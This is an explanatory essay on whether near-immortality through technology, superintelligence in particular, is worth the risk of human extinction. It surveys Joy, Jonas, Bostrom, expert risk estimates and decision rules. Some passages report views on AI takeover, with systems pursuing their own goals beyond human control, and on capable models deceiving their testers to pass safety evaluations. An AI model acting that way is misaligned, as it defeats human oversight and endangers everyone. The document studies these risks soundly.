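# Is near-immortality through technology worth the risk of human extinction?

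## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Near-immortality is life without ageing. People who had it would still die of accidents, violence or untreatable diseases, but they would not grow frail, and their chance of dying would not rise with age. Futurists have proposed several routes to such a life, including genetic engineering, molecular machines that repair the body, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task and could therefore work out the necessary medicine. Some of these technologies might also kill everyone. Whether near-immortality is worth that risk is an ethical question, though people have also applied a good deal of arithmetic and economics to it.

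The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that no one should pursue near-immortality without considering the added risk of extinction, and that some knowledge should not be sought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached nearly the opposite view. On his simplest calculation, launching superintelligence would increase the average lifespan of people now alive unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded about 97%.

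### Terms and two small sums

Extinction risk is the probability that a technology kills every human being. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose any prospect of a decent future or of running their own affairs. Many published estimates are of existential risk, and a reader who mistakes them for estimates of extinction risk will think extinction is more likely than the estimators do.

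The usual way to weigh a gamble is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years, and a surgeon offers her an operation that will leave her with 100 years to live if it works and kill her if it fails. If it works 80% of the time, her expected remaining life with the operation is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 years, twice what she has without it. If it killed 60% of patients, the two options would be equal, since 0.4 × 100 = 40. That 60% is the break-even risk, the risk at which taking the gamble and refusing it are equally good on a stated measure, here years of life.

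She might still refuse at 30%, because she dreads dying this week more than she values decades she can barely imagine. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the benefits of advanced AI, and this can differ from the person's break-even risk. Two adjustments can bring the calculation closer to how people feel. Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. Diminishing returns mean that each extra year of life or unit of wealth adds less value than the one before.

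How much life people stand to gain depends on the mortality rate, the yearly probability of dying. If that rate stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, just as someone rolling a die waits six rolls on average for a six. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.05% to 0.08% a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's rate at 0.07% permanently. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, compared with 2,000 and 1,250 at the two ends of the range. Lifespans at 0.07% would vary widely, with about 93% of people surviving their first century, half dying within a thousand years, and some 3% living past 5,000.

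The sum also depends on whose lives are included. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever anyone now chooses. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist also count, so the loss from extinction includes every later generation as well as the present one. The surgery example leaves this issue out because nobody's existence depends on what the patient decides.

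### Joy's essay

Joy cofounded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. His earlier work at Berkeley had grown into one of the main versions of the Unix operating system. His essay, which the magazine *Wired* published in April 2000, is partly a memoir, and in it he takes care to explain that he is not a Luddite.

Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar at a technology conference with the philosopher John Searle. Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, joined them and resumed an argument that he and Searle had been having on stage. Kurzweil held that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone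 whose record he respected make a strong case that it was possible in the near term. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a utopia in which humans gain near-immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy became sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

The book included one account of how things might go wrong, which Kurzweil had quoted from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski imagined people handing one decision after another to machines, because the machines decided better, until society was too complex for people to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. A Kaczynski bomb had badly hurt one of Joy's friends, but Joy admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning. He found a harsher version in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans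 to the marsupials of South America. Placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems arrived from the north, and almost all of the marsupials died out within a few thousand years.

Joy then flew to Los Angeles to put all this over dinner to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil's book had already quoted Hillis on what he hoped to gain personally, "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". Both men were well informed, but Hillis was content to accept the risks and Joy was not.

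In 2000, the near-immortality under discussion was Kurzweil's idea of transferring a person's consciousness into a machine. Joy doubted that the result would still be that person, or even human. This is a serious objection to uploading, but it doesn't apply to medicine that keeps an ordinary body young, which is all that Bostrom's 1,400 years require. A reader in 2026 therefore has to set the objection aside and ask how much of Joy's case remains.

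Joy wrote mostly about the dangers of three technologies, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR. He granted that each had great promise. Genetic engineering might soon treat or cure most diseases, and nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom, might deal with many of the rest. Together they could lengthen the average life considerably. But genetic engineering could also let someone make a new plague, by accident or on purpose. Nanotechnology might produce "gray goo", tiny replicating machines that spread like pollen and consume the living world in days. And robots more capable than people might displace them.

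Joy gave two reasons why genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The first was that engineered organisms and replicating machines can make more of themselves, so a single accident can grow without further help from anyone, whereas a bomb goes off only once. The second was that GNR weapons would be easier to develop. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale operations. With GNR, Joy thought, a small group or even one person would need only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, so every step towards danger would also be a product that somebody wanted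 to buy. Even government physicists, he noted, had gone ahead with the first atomic test, Trinity, after worrying that it might set fire to the atmosphere.

A quarter of a century later, the two parts have held up differently. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, the machines behind the gray goo scenario, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. The point about knowledge still fits engineered pathogens well. It fits advanced AI less well, because companies have so far trained their strongest models in enormous data centres that no lone fanatic could build, although a thief can copy a finished model. The main worry in discussions of AI today, that people will be unable to control systems cleverer than themselves, owes more to Moravec's example of the marsupials than to self-replication.

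### The closing argument

Joy considers two ways to keep the technologies and escape the danger. Humanity could spread into space, but most people would be left behind, and the dangers might well follow those who left. It could also build defences, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but he argues that a shield that powerful could itself attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concludes that the remaining option is what he calls relinquishment, which means choosing not to develop the technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

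The argument of the final pages can then be set out as follows.

1. Unlimited pursuit of these technologies carries a high risk of total destruction.
2. Neither escape nor defence will remove that risk while the pursuit continues.
3. More knowledge and more goods have only limited worth.
4. Near-immortality is one utopia among several, and may not be the most desirable.
5. Therefore people should limit the pursuit, including the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

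Joy devotes most of his effort to the first premise, but he mainly argues that destruction is possible and describes how it might happen. He bases his claim that the probability is high on other people's estimates and on his own experience that engineers overrate their designs. He gives the second premise a few paragraphs, which show that particular shields would be dangerous but not that all would be.

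The third premise is an assertion. Joy appeals to common sense, to Thoreau's remark that people are rich in proportion to what they can leave alone, and to the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. Many readers will agree, but medicine is also a product of knowledge, and people who are ill usually want more of it.

For the fourth, Joy drew on the French writer Jacques Attali, who had described how dreams of utopia changed over time. The earliest was Eternity, which people hoped to reach through death, in the company of the gods. Hebrews and Greeks dreamed instead of an ideal city where Liberty would flourish. As market society grew, others saw that the liberty of some would mean the alienation of the rest, and they sought Equality. Attali proposed a fourth utopia, Fraternity, which rests on altruism and ties each person's happiness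 to that of others. Joy saw Kurzweil's project as a technological approach to Eternity, and he preferred Fraternity.

The passage is humane, but its argument is weak. The fact that other things are worth wanting does not show that a longer life is worth little, since death also ends a person's enjoyment of liberty, equality and fraternity. Joy gives no reason why people could not have both a long life and a fraternal one.

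To reach his conclusion, Joy also needs to show that the gains, whatever their size, are too small to justify the risk, but he never compares them. Nor does he mention that if people decline the gamble, everyone now alive will die anyway, mostly of the diseases of old age. Treating this as irrelevant, perhaps because the survival of humanity matters in a way that individual deaths do not, would need an ethical defence, which he does not give.

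Joy makes two claims within a few lines of each other. The weaker one is that nobody should pursue near-immortality without considering the "commensurate increase in the risk of extinction". This is hard to dispute, but it cannot settle the question by itself, since Bostrom does consider the risk and still favours going ahead. The stronger claim is that "certain knowledge is too dangerous and is best forgone". Joy applies this to knowledge and material goods, but not to near-immortality, where he only suggests that people rethink their choice of utopia. The difference may matter little in practice, since anyone who gave up the dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would probably be giving up near-immortality too.

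### Estimates of the risk, then and now

Joy cited two estimates of humanity's chances of survival. The philosopher John Leslie, in a 1996 book on human extinction, had put the risk of extinction at 30% or more. He thought it substantially higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument. According to this argument, people should be reluctant to believe they are among the very earliest humans who will ever live, so they should raise their initial estimate of the extinction risk. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy gives no time frame for either estimate, and neither is limited to a single technology. They are now of interest mainly as a record of what informed people were willing to say in 2000.

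Since then the discussion has narrowed to AI, and there are many more estimates. The largest set comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures, and even without the most extreme tenth, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Estimates from prominent individuals vary just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 20%; Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%; and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

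Forecasters asked about a more precisely defined event gave lower numbers. In May and June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. Extinction would be much worse than this, so a consistent forecaster would have to give it a lower probability still.

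In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who leads work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

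Then, in November, Paul Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback, had recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. He opened by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The fullest quotations are in *Driverless* (Wells 2026).

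A week later, he said on a podcast that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This is compatible with his three-year figure, since he expects much of the danger to come later in that period. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover or soon after, but he also describes a case in which people survive but can no longer govern themselves. Joy would still consider that a disaster, though it might barely affect a calculation that counts only years of life.

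Within six months of each other, one set of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at about 1%, even with rapid progress, and a leading researcher put the chance of a takeover by late 2029 at about half. The estimates differ partly because they concern different events, and perhaps partly because of developments in the months between them. Christiano called the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months extremely alarming. But much of the gap must be plain disagreement, and there is no agreed way to resolve it.

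Statisticians calculate the mortality rate of 0.07% a year by counting deaths among very large numbers of young adults, and others can check the figure by counting again. Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction that way. Forecasters can't build a track record on it either, as they can on elections or epidemics, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened. Estimates instead depend on a series of judgements about how soon superintelligence will come, how hard it will be to control and how governments will respond, and people who differ a little on each end up with very different estimates. Hinton, who in one interview put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, said in the same conversation that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

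The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an evening about the dangers of AI, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

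Agreement on a figure is also weak evidence when people can borrow it from one another. In the main experiment, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks this agreement is more likely an echo of published polls and other human writing in the models' training data than a real consensus, and nearly a fifth of the models' explanations did refer to surveys, experts or forecasters. Human experts read the same polls, so some of them have probably moved towards 10% too.

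The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, concludes that such figures make claims that no data support look scientific. This is a fair warning against false precision, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because a confident estimate of 0.1% has no more data behind it than one of 10%. Anyone deciding whether to build the technology is relying on some estimate, stated or not.

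How much the uncertainty matters depends on how the estimate is used. Joy took a risk of 30% or more as a reason to give up the pursuit, but on Bostrom's simplest measure, a risk of 30% or even 60% would be a reason to go ahead. They could accept every figure above and still disagree about whether to go ahead, unless the true risk turned out to be negligible or close to certain.

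## Should a risk of total destruction be refused whatever the gain?

Bostrom weighs the risk of extinction against what people might gain by taking it. Some philosophers hold that people may gamble with many things but never with the survival of humanity, however many centuries of life they might win. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known defence of this view in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, two decades before Joy's essay.

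### Jonas's rule

Jonas thought earlier moral philosophers could assume that an action's main effects would be nearby and soon. He argued that modern technology had invalidated this assumption, because people's power to change the world and themselves was growing faster than their ability to foresee the results. He concluded that nobody may make the existence or the essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, rightly called this imperative stark.

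Part of Jonas's case for refusing such a risk is that when forecasts conflict, people should act on the bad one, even if the hopeful one has equally good support. He also wanted them to picture the disaster vividly enough to fear it, which he called the "heuristics of fear". Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, points out that this advice is about what to do and leaves open what to believe.

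Rendall compares acting on conflicting risk estimates to insuring a house. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 1,000. The owner thinks the first has a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. Insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to her after a fire. Its expected benefit is about $230 a year, so she should buy it, even though most of that benefit comes from the estimate she trusts less. By the same reasoning, someone with equal confidence in extinction estimates of 0.1% and 10% should act on a figure of about 5%.

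This gives the pessimist more influence than a vote among experts would, but not a veto. Bostrom would accept a 5% risk without hesitation. Jonas moved from caution to prohibition by appealing to a duty like the one a parent has to a newborn, which doesn't depend on the parent having agreed to it. He did not derive this duty from the rights of future people, since people who don't exist yet can't claim any. He argued that living things strive to go on existing, that this makes existence better than non-existence, and that humans, who alone can understand this, must preserve the conditions for it. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks this argument requires a rational metaphysics that Jonas never managed to establish. Many who share Jonas's conclusion now base it on the value of future generations instead.

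Jonas did allow a statesman to risk a nation's existence to avert a supreme evil, but not to win a supreme good, because people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. Near-immortality could count as either averting an evil or winning a good. For a woman of eighty, ageing is a fatal condition, and a medicine that stopped it would save her life. Humanity as a whole, though, has always replaced its dead with children and can go on doing so, which makes near-immortality look like an improvement rather than a rescue. Jonas judged from the standpoint of humanity, so his rule forbids the gamble. Someone who judges from the woman's standpoint may understand the rule and still think it protects humanity when it should protect her.

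The word "essence" could broaden the rule. If ageing and the succession of generations are part of what makes a life human, a strict follower of Jonas might reject near-immortality even if it were completely safe.

### The argument from ruin

People who reject Jonas's metaphysics can reach a similar conclusion by thinking about gambling. Ruin is a loss that ends the game. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets everything she has each round, with a 90% chance of doubling it and a 10% chance of losing it all. Her expected wealth grows by 80% a round. After 20 rounds it is about $127,000, but there is an 88% chance that she has nothing. The average is high only because of the 12% of cases in which she has more than a million dollars.

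If thousands of people took the same gamble, the winners could compensate the losers. But humanity has only itself to stake, and if it loses, there will be no winners to help. Even very large disasters short of extinction leave survivors who can rebuild and learn from what went wrong. Engineers have made most technologies safe by letting them fail and then fixing them, which nobody could do after extinction.

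The argument is strong against taking such gambles repeatedly, but weaker against taking one once, which is roughly what Bostrom has in mind. It also needs the premise that humanity's ruin is what counts, rather than each person's, because death is ruin for the person who dies, and people now alive face that even if they decline the gamble.

### Precaution and maximin

The precautionary principle, which appears in much environmental law, is a milder rule. It lets governments restrict a dangerous activity before scientists are sure of the harm. Bertrand explains that these measures are provisional, and that officials weigh them against their costs and can relax them as evidence comes in. On his reading of Jonas, however, the uncertainty never goes away, and the mere possibility of the worst case is enough reason to refuse the risk.

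Under maximin, a more exact rule from decision theory, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rendall describes a doctor who can treat a patient's acne with a drug that will relieve it, or with another that has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. Maximin favours the safer drug, as would almost any sensible rule. But the economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that maximin also forbids a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job to fly to Chicago for a much better one, because the plane might crash. Maximin treats the two cases alike because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

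Its defenders therefore confine it to special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls set out three conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapted them to environmental catastrophe and added a fourth:

1. The people choosing have no reliable probabilities to work with.
2. They care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
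3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The threats are realistic ones.

The gamble for near-immortality plainly meets the third condition, and the spread of expert estimates suggests that it meets the first. The fourth is open to argument, although surveys in which AI researchers give a median estimate of 5% make it hard to call the threat a fantasy. The second is the hardest to meet, because the cautious option guarantees only ordinary lifespans, and people dying at the end of one often care a great deal about having more. A defender of maximin would need a good argument for Joy's low opinion of near-immortality, and Joy did not give one. By its defenders' own conditions, maximin doesn't apply unless a much longer life is worth little.

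### A bridge, a street and a line

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine that they are in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A canal bridge has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and anyone sane would decline. Häggström was writing in August, when the AI company OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5. He thought its chief executive had a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because vastly more lives were at stake, nobody knew the probability of disaster, and the driver, unlike the chief executive, had asked the people he would put at risk.

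He grants that a new AI model might also do far more good than saving five minutes, and this difference is decisive for near-immortality. Suppose all three passengers have a fatal illness and the only hospital with a cure is across the canal. Most people would then tell the driver to go at a 1% risk, and probably at 20%. The original example is persuasive largely because the gain is so small. The altered version leaves out everybody outside the car, including anyone who might be born later, and a follower of Jonas would say the real objection concerns them.

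Häggström also shows why nobody can refuse every risk. He would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of a fatal crash, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. Crossing a street probably even has a more than 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of setting off a global catastrophe, because small events can have large effects. For example, a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. A ban on all risk to humanity would stop people from leaving the house, and might rule out staying home as well.

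Critics of precaution warn against taking it too far. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Noahpinion observes that someone could tell a story of doom about nearly any technology, including video games and universal literacy, and thinks that an intelligent species too afraid of extinction to invent anything would be using its time badly. The economist William Nordhaus warned that treating extinction as infinitely bad could justify wars to prevent barely noticeable shifts of power in the distant future.

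Rendall answers by restricting the ban to dangers that have a well-understood mechanism and where there is good reason to think that acting is riskier than holding back. Cutting greenhouse emissions could conceivably lead to a depression, then to militarist governments and nuclear war, but there is much better reason to fear the emissions. The restriction excludes most of the fanciful cases, but the ban still needs a probability threshold, because a danger can have a well-understood mechanism and still be very unlikely. Anyone who objects to the taxi driver but crosses streets has to set that threshold somewhere between 10<sup>-30</sup> and 1%.

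### Very small chances of very large losses

Expected value seems to offer a way to draw the line. Häggström calculates that a product with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would cause 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses." He takes the figure seriously, but he won't say that it alone makes releasing the product wrong.

His hesitation comes from a long dispute dating back to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes it rational to try to believe in God. The argument fails because the reward is infinite. Someone who goes out for a hamburger instead also has some small chance of becoming a believer, and any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so both choices come out equally good. Rendall notes that extinction avoids this problem because the loss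 would be enormous but finite.

Finite stakes also cause problems. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed this with an argument, simplified here. A man has one year to live. A stranger offers him ten years in return for a 0.1% chance of dying on the spot. That seems a good trade. The stranger then offers to multiply the ten years by ten for another 0.1% chance of death, and so on. Each trade looks as good as the one before, but if the man makes 10,000 of them, his chance of surviving is about one in 22,000. He has almost certainly given up his year for an unimaginably long life he will not get.

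To avoid this, he must either refuse a trade at some point, giving up a vastly longer life to avoid a 0.1% risk, or deny that a series of improvements leaves him better off. Beckstead and Thomas found that every theory of how to value gambles has an unwelcome feature of this kind. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold doesn't help much, since anyone could split a large risk into many small ones and ignore each of them.

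The dispute matters for a risk of one in a million or one in a trillion, but it has little bearing on a risk of 5% or 10%, which people do not ignore when deciding about surgery. People who accept the published estimates for AI therefore cannot dismiss the danger as Pascalian.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The people who planned the first atomic test had to decide in practice how much risk of total destruction to accept. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. Colleagues soon found the idea implausible, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why in a report. Even using assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the hot air would radiate energy faster than the reactions could supply it, so any reaction would die out.

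Häggström draws attention to the report's last sentence, where the three experts call "further work on the subject highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. It is odd that they recommended further work on whether the test would end the world when the test had already taken place. The report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so it can't have been the paper anyone relied on in July 1945, though the calculations behind it were older.

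Writers often say that the physicists put the chance of ignition at three in a million. Joy presents the figure as the result of a revised calculation, and Rendall also treats it as the size of the risk. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine article about an interview with Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had come out higher than three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that there had never been any such chance. The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gives no probability of ignition. It compares a rate of heating with a rate of cooling, and a probability could only have expressed doubt about whether the comparison was correct.

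If Buck reported him accurately, Compton had something very like a Faust parameter. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so his limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. That is small compared with the toll of the war he hoped to end, but very large for a decision that a handful of people made in secret.

### Colliders, and whether the safety case is right

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened on Long Island in 2000, was built solely to gain knowledge. Before it opened, some people feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into matter like itself. Four physicists reviewed the danger at the laboratory's request and argued from theory that dangerous strangelets were almost impossible. They also pointed out that the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at similar energies.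 A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, used such natural collisions to calculate that the risk from the collider was at most two in a hundred million.

Many people found this reassuring, but the physicist Adrian Kent did not. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he converted the bounds into expected deaths. The CERN group's bound was compatible with as many as 120, and the laboratory reviewers' most cautious bound with 60,000. No ethics committee would approve an ordinary experiment with that many expected deaths. Kent calculated that consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would require a risk no higher than about 10<sup>-15</sup> a year, even ignoring future generations. He was criticising the use of these bounds as sufficient reassurance. They are upper limits, and the reviewers' theoretical arguments pointed to a real risk far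 below them.

Another worry was that a collision might destabilise empty space and destroy everything at the speed of light. The fact that this has not yet happened in nature is not reassuring, because nobody would have survived to observe it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom, in *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (2005), avoided this problem by using the ages of planets. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike less than once in a billion years.

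Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts announce that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they mean that this is the chance if their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the announced figure. Good physicists make such mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the American bomb test Castle Bravo expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. Having several independent arguments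 for safety helps a great deal, since all of them would have to fail together.

Collider physicists could cite the Moon's survival under cosmic rays and a theory that had passed decades of tests. People who build advanced AI have no comparable natural evidence or well-tested theory. Häggström notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged in the accompanying report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but added that "further research is needed". He thinks that testing cannot settle the matter for more capable systems, because a system able to deceive its testers could pass. In such a case nearly all of the risk lies in the second term of the formula, and a one-in-a-million limit like Compton's is no use because developers cannot show that they have met it.

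### The Faust parameter, and how risks add up

*Should GPT exist?*, the February 2023 post in which Aaronson coined the term, defines it more narrowly than people now use it. There it means the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. This definition does not count longer life among the gains. Someone who would accept a 2% risk to learn the quantum theory of gravity might well accept a higher one if they also gained a thousand years to study it.

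Some readers took the 2% as a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was only the risk he would tolerate. Confusingly, he then also forecast a chance of about 2% that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

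Häggström declines to give his own Faust parameter, beyond saying that it is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the present risk from AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying any such figure to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company. With independent risks, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 82% after ten releases and first drops below half after 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases within 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

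The total risk depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the real uncertainty is whether people can control these systems at all, then surviving the first ten releases is good evidence about the eleventh, and the total may be much lower. But later models are more capable, and a method of control that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. Rendall writes that if humanity keeps running even small existential risks, century after century, it is "bound to lose the gamble", but this holds only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 2% and halves each time, the total never reaches 4%.

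Accumulated risk matters more to people who expect to live for a very long time. Rendall cites the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, for a 10% risk of human extinction per century. Someone with forty years left may hardly notice such a risk. For people who no longer age, it would add about 0.105% a year to the 0.07% risk of death from accidents and other causes, cutting their life expectancy from about 1,400 years to about 570. A society that gained near-immortality by accepting extinction risks would have to stop accepting them at once to get the full benefit.

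### When refusing is also a gamble

The strongest objection to absolute refusal is that every option may carry a risk of extinction. Aaronson thought the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century was well above 2% even before AI, from nuclear war, runaway climate change or the collapse of ecosystems, and he hoped AI might help. He also recalls campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s who were certain they were saving the world from nuclear power but, in his view, left it more dependent on fossil fuels. If every option does carry a risk of extinction, a rule against ever taking that risk does not help people choose between them. Maximin has the same weakness, since extinction would be the worst outcome of both going ahead and refusing.

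Suppose that humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction over the next century without superintelligence, and that superintelligence would cut this to 1% if it didn't kill everyone itself. The chance of survival is then 90% without superintelligence and (1 − *p*) × 0.99 with it, where *p* is the probability that it kills everyone. The two are equal when *p* is about 9%, so someone who cared only about human survival should take the gamble if *p* is lower than that.

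Defenders of refusal can question both the background risk and the cut to 1%. The natural part of the background risk is small. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019, from how long *Homo sapiens* has already lasted, that natural causes almost certainly have less than a one-in-14,000 chance of ending the species in any year, or about 0.7% a century at most. The rest comes from human activities such as keeping nuclear arsenals or engineering pathogens, and people could reduce many of those dangers through treaties, vaccines and better laboratories without a new gamble. The cut to 1% is a hope about a technology that nobody has built, so Jonas's advice to give the bad forecast priority over the good one applies fully.

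They can also replace the absolute rule with a more workable one, which is to choose whatever makes human extinction least likely. This would keep most of what Jonas wanted, including his allowance for gambles that avert a supreme evil, and it could favour building superintelligence if doing so lowered the risk of extinction. But if two technologies left humanity equally likely to survive, people following this rule would have to treat them the same, even if one gave everyone 1,400 years and the other added nothing to anybody's life.

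## How much extinction risk would a very long life be worth to people now alive?

In a working paper released in February 2026, Bostrom calculated how large a risk of extinction would still leave people now alive with longer lives on average. He considered only those people and left humanity's long-term survival aside. Nearly all of them will be dead within a century unless medicine changes drastically.

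### Surgery or roulette

Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, co-wrote a 2023 article arguing that it is riskier. A roulette player is healthy when he picks up the revolver, and if he survives, he has only the life he already had, which is far too little to justify a one-in-six chance of dying.

Bostrom thinks the comparison starts from the wrong baseline, because about 170,000 people already die every day and the rest of us are on course to die too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

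He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without it, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of killing her at once, but if it works, she gains many years in better health. Her decision depends on how she feels about risk, how much she values later years, how much better she would feel, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available, and each of these has a counterpart in the decision about superintelligence.

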